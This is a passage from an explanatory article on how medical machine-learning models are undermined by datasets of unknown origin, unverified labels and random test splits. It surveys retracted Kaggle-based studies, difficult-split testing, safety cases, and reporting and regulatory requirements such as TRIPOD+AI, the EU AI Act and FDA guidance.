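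The person who uploaded the stroke data had warned that the source was private and that the data were for education, not research. Some of the studies named a source anyway, but Retraction Watch lists conflicting claims: clinics in Bangladesh, clinical volunteers and electronic records from the consulting firm McKinsey & Company.

Kaggle told Retraction Watch that it relies on users to describe where their data come from. It considers synthetic data legitimate for benchmarking and development, but not as primary evidence for medical decisions, and said the two datasets did not break its terms of service. This policy is defensible for a site where people practise programming, but it means that a dataset's presence or popularity there is not evidence of its quality.

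Even so, some researchers treated a dataset's popularity as evidence of its quality. When Gibson and a colleague questioned one study on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers, its corresponding author replied by citing 25 other articles that used the same data. The journal later retracted the study. Review articles can spread the problem because few readers go back to the original data. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a systematic review of kidney disease models, guards against this by recording which studies reused the same patients, so that repeated tests on one dataset do not count as independent confirmation.

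### Why cleaning cannot repair data of unknown origin

If the 6,939 repeated rows are copies, an analyst should delete them, because one copy can end up in the training data and another in the test data. If they are different patients with the same values, deleting them distorts the estimated risks. The rows look identical in both cases, so the right choice depends on how the table was compiled.

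The missing dates cause a similar problem, because a stroke can raise blood glucose. If staff measured glucose after the stroke, a model that links high glucose to stroke would partly be detecting strokes that had already happened. No statistical correction can establish whether the measurement or the stroke came first.

Invented records can also be cleaner than real ones. A table generated from a formula would contain no typing errors, and every label would follow from the formula. As with artificial patients from a generator, a model could do well on test records drawn at random from it and still be wrong about real patients.

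Data of uncertain origin can be useful for comparing algorithms. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* used 1,000 records from a public repository whose documentation does not make clear whether the patients are real. The paper states this and uses the dataset only to benchmark methods.

By contrast, Daskivich, Gandhi and Ogunyemi (2026) published a well-documented dataset, *Data from: Detecting diabetic retinopathy through machine learning*, for predicting an eye complication of diabetes. The training and internal test data come from 40,631 patients whom one large urban health system saw between 2015 and 2017, and the dataset includes a separate set for external validation. Each file comes in two versions, one with the original gaps and one with the gaps filled in, so users can tell measurements from estimates. This documentation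 doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct, but a reviewer would know whom to ask about them.

### Labels that nobody verified

*Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, 2026) describes another case, a Kaggle collection of photographs of children's faces for training models to recognise autism. Its creator had taken the photographs from websites related to autism, and nobody had checked which children had a diagnosis. By December 2025, more than 90 published papers had used the data. The publisher Springer Nature took action on nearly 40 publications.

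The pseudonymous blogger Smut Clyde (2026) reports in *Burt! This bloke won't Kaggle!* that the collection contained 2,940 photographs, half of them labelled autistic. After Kaggle took it down, other people uploaded copies, one of which had grown to 3,374 images. A paper that cites such a copy may not indicate where the pictures first came from.

The labels may partly reflect where the creator found each picture. If the two halves came from different kinds of website, a network could separate them by lighting, background or image quality. It would then score well on any test set drawn at random from the same pictures, because the test set would contain the same differences.

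Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026) reports that more than a dozen papers since 2023 describe models that predict blood type from fingerprints with high accuracy. Their images seem to come from a single collection that contains no blood types. If somebody assigned the labels at random, no model could predict them for new people better than always guessing the most common type would. High accuracy would then have to come from a fault in the test, such as altered copies of one fingerprint in both the training and the test data.

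Dominy proposes that outside experts certify datasets and that registries store them with blockchain technology, which makes later changes detectable. Only the experts could catch diagnoses that were already wrong when a dataset entered the registry.

### Tracing the data and testing elsewhere

Before a hospital uses a model, someone should be able to state where and when staff collected the records, who made the diagnoses, which patients the developers left out and what they changed. These details can expose faults that a search for unusual records would miss. IEEE Spectrum reported on a review of 62 COVID-19 imaging studies, 16 of which used images of children's lungs as healthy controls without mentioning it. The researchers then tested their models on adults with COVID-19. Even if every image was genuine and every label correct, the models could have learned to tell children from adults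 instead of detecting the disease.

Developers can carry out such an audit themselves. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* pooled retinal photographs from three sources, but the collection failed the study's own provenance audit. The researchers rebuilt it and reported the original and corrected results side by side.

Testing a model on patients from another place or period can reveal whether it depends on local habits or equipment, but many models never have such an external test. *Hypoglycaemia Risk Prediction Models for Type 2 Diabetes* reviewed 45 models that predict low blood sugar. Most had good reported performance, but most also lacked an external test and had a high risk of bias, and the review does not recommend any of them for clinical practice.

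A model that passes its tests at one hospital may still fail at the next. In the sepsis data from Ebrahim's study, a higher event rate among the new patients was enough to make every model's predicted risks inaccurate. A hospital should therefore also test the model on its own recent patients before staff see any predictions.

The results also need to be broken down by type of patient, because a good average can hide poor performance in a subgroup, as it did with the untreated collapsed lungs. This takes far more patients than a single overall figure. If a model catches nine of ten patients with an event, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 56% to almost 100%. If it catches 90 of 100, the interval is 82–95%. At an event rate of 10%, finding 100 events takes about 1,000 patients. For a subgroup that makes up 5% of all patients, that means about 20,000 records, or 1,000 patients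 from the subgroup whom the hospital has sought out.

### Random splits and worst cases

Developers usually divide their data at random. In tenfold cross-validation, they test the model on each tenth of the records in turn after training it on the rest. Each tenth has roughly the same mix of easy and difficult patients, so the result measures average performance. In the blood-marker example, a random test set of 100 patients has a 66% chance of containing none of the four with very low values. Cross-validation would include all four, but they would hardly affect the average accuracy.

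Recaido and Kovalerchuk (2022), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Self-Service High-Risk Decision-Making*, argue that developers of high-risk systems should look for a difficult split on purpose. They used 683 records from the Wisconsin breast cancer data, drew each one as a line on a graph and looked for the area where benign and malignant cases overlapped most. They put 68 records from that area into the test set and trained on the rest. These are the results for five of their eight models:

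| Model | Average accuracy, ten random splits | Worst random split | Difficult split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 97.2% | 91.3% | 82.3% |
| Support vector machine | 97.1% | 92.8% | 80.8% |
| Logistic regression | 96.8% | 92.7% | 79.4% |
| Naive Bayes | 96.1% | 92.7% | 86.7% |
| Decision tree | 94.7% | 91.3% | 82.5% |

All the models did much worse on the difficult split than on their worst random split. The ranking also changed, with nearest neighbours first in cross-validation but naive Bayes first on the difficult records. This is weak evidence for choosing naive Bayes, because with 68 records its lead over nearest neighbours is about three patients.

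The difficult split also made the task harder than it would be in practice, because moving the overlapping records into the test set left the models with fewer such cases to learn from. A hospital would train its final model on all of them. But Recaido and Kovalerchuk call their result an upper estimate of the worst case, so an even harder split may exist.

A low score on a difficult split may reflect the data rather than a bad model. If a test set contained only patients with a raised marker, even the best possible rule would be only 60% accurate. If it contained only patients with very low values, the decision tree would get every one wrong, while a model with a separate risk for each marker level would get them all right. Comparing predicted with observed risks helps to show whether the data or the model explains the low score. The tree's predicted risk of 40% is correct for the raised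 group, but its prediction of 1.5% is far too low for the group with very low values.

### How a clinical hazard becomes a requirement on data

Test results don't determine how good is good enough. Engineers in safety-critical industries answer that question with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Ozturk (2025), in *Assuring AI Safety for Managing Risk of Myocardial Infarction*, a doctoral thesis at the University of York, applies this approach to a model that predicts heart attacks in people with type 2 diabetes. It combines three methods:

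1. SHARD is a way of listing how a system's output could go wrong, for example by being absent, late or incorrect, and what would follow. A false negative could mean a missed diagnosis, and a false positive could mean unnecessary treatment.
2. A bow-tie diagram has the dangerous event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The analyst adds barriers on both sides.
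3. Goal Structuring Notation is a type of diagram that divides the claim that the system is safe into smaller claims and links each one to evidence.

Ozturk used Connected Bradford, a large dataset of real health records, and turned the hazards into safety requirements before building the model. These requirements guided decisions such as how to handle class imbalance and combine algorithms. The thesis also tests how performance changes when selected features have more missing values.

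For the blood-marker hospital, the same reasoning could produce these requirements:

| Hazard | Cause in the data | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff send home a patient with a very low marker | Sparse region: four records, merged with the normal group | The model must flag or refer such patients | Separate results for this group |
| Frail patients get no alarm | Label noise: the label is transfer to intensive care | The label must record deterioration itself | Review of a random sample of frail patients' charts |
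| Staff treat a 40% risk as safe | Class overlap in the raised group | The model must report a probability | Predicted and observed risk in this group |
| One typing error changes everyone's risk | Outlier: a value in the wrong unit | Software must check units and keep the original value | Results with and without the corrected records |

The first row shows why it helps to begin with the hazard. Four patients who all deteriorated are already enough to justify flagging this group at a 10% threshold, so the urgent requirement concerns how the model handles them. A developer who began with the dataset might instead ask for more records of every kind.

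A developer can still meet a sensible requirement in a harmful way. To miss fewer heart attacks, for example, they might balance the classes by resampling, which usually achieves no more than lowering the decision threshold would and distorts the predicted risks. A safety case also covers only the hazards that someone thought of. Ozturk lists external validation as future work, so the thesis does not yet show that its argument would hold at another hospital.

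### What guidelines and regulators require

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) specifies what researchers should report about a prediction model, including the source and dates of the data, how they assessed outcomes, how they chose the sample size and how they dealt with missing values. A companion tool, PROBAST+AI, is for people who judge such studies. *Machine learning-based prediction model for postpartum stress urinary incontinence risk* explains that PROBAST+AI covers participants and data sources, predictors, outcomes and analysis, with 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. The tool adds checks for leakage between training and test data, class imbalance and fairness.

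These tools help readers decide whether they can judge a model at all, as *From explainability to clinical actionability* puts it, but they do not prove that the model is useful. A study could meet a reporting requirement by accurately stating that its data came from an unverifiable Kaggle table, and its model would still be unfit for patients.

Many studies leave out information about their data. The 125 stroke and diabetes studies reported only about 7% of the information on data origin that TRIPOD+AI calls for. Reporting was better in the 30 studies of oesophageal cancer treatment reviewed in *Machine learning applications in predicting pharmacological treatment outcomes and responses*. All but one described the context in which the researchers had collected their data, but only five addressed class imbalance. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*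 found that machine-learning studies followed TRIPOD less closely than conventional ones. It judged the two groups against different versions of TRIPOD, so some of the gap may come from the newer version's extra requirements.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will make parts of this a legal requirement for high-risk systems, which include medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Developers will have to document where their data came from, how they labelled and cleaned them, and what gaps remain. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. They must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system.

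The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties. They now start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and on 2 December 2027 for a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes triage of emergency patients.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, issued the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* in January 2025. It recommends that companies describe how they collected their data and established the correct diagnosis for each case, keep test data separate from training data, and report results for relevant subgroups. Such guidance does not bind companies in the way Article 10 will.

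The four documents cover the defects unevenly:

| Defect | TRIPOD+AI | PROBAST+AI | Article 10 | FDA draft guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise | How researchers assessed the outcome | Whether the outcome is sound | Labelling; freedom from errors | How the company established the diagnosis |
| Class overlap | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Sparse regions | Sample size and subgroups | Sample size and fairness | Representative data; known gaps | Representative data; subgroup results |
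| Outliers | Data preparation | Handling of data in the analysis | Cleaning; freedom from errors | Data processing |

None of them sets a maximum share of wrong labels or a minimum number of patients per subgroup, because the right figure depends on the use. The developer must also decide what counts as an error. Deleting the eight unexpected deteriorations from the normal group would make the example dataset look as if it had fewer errors, but it would also make the dataset less representative, and Article 10 requires data to be both representative and free of errors.

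FDA authorisation is weak evidence that an AI device benefits patients. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reports that of 1,357 authorised AI devices, only 34 (2.5%) were linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Researchers had measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital, for only three devices. The others may still have been tested, because a company can measure accuracy on stored scans without registering a trial. But even with flawless data, such a test measures only how often the device is right, and a patient's outcome also depends on how staff use its answer.
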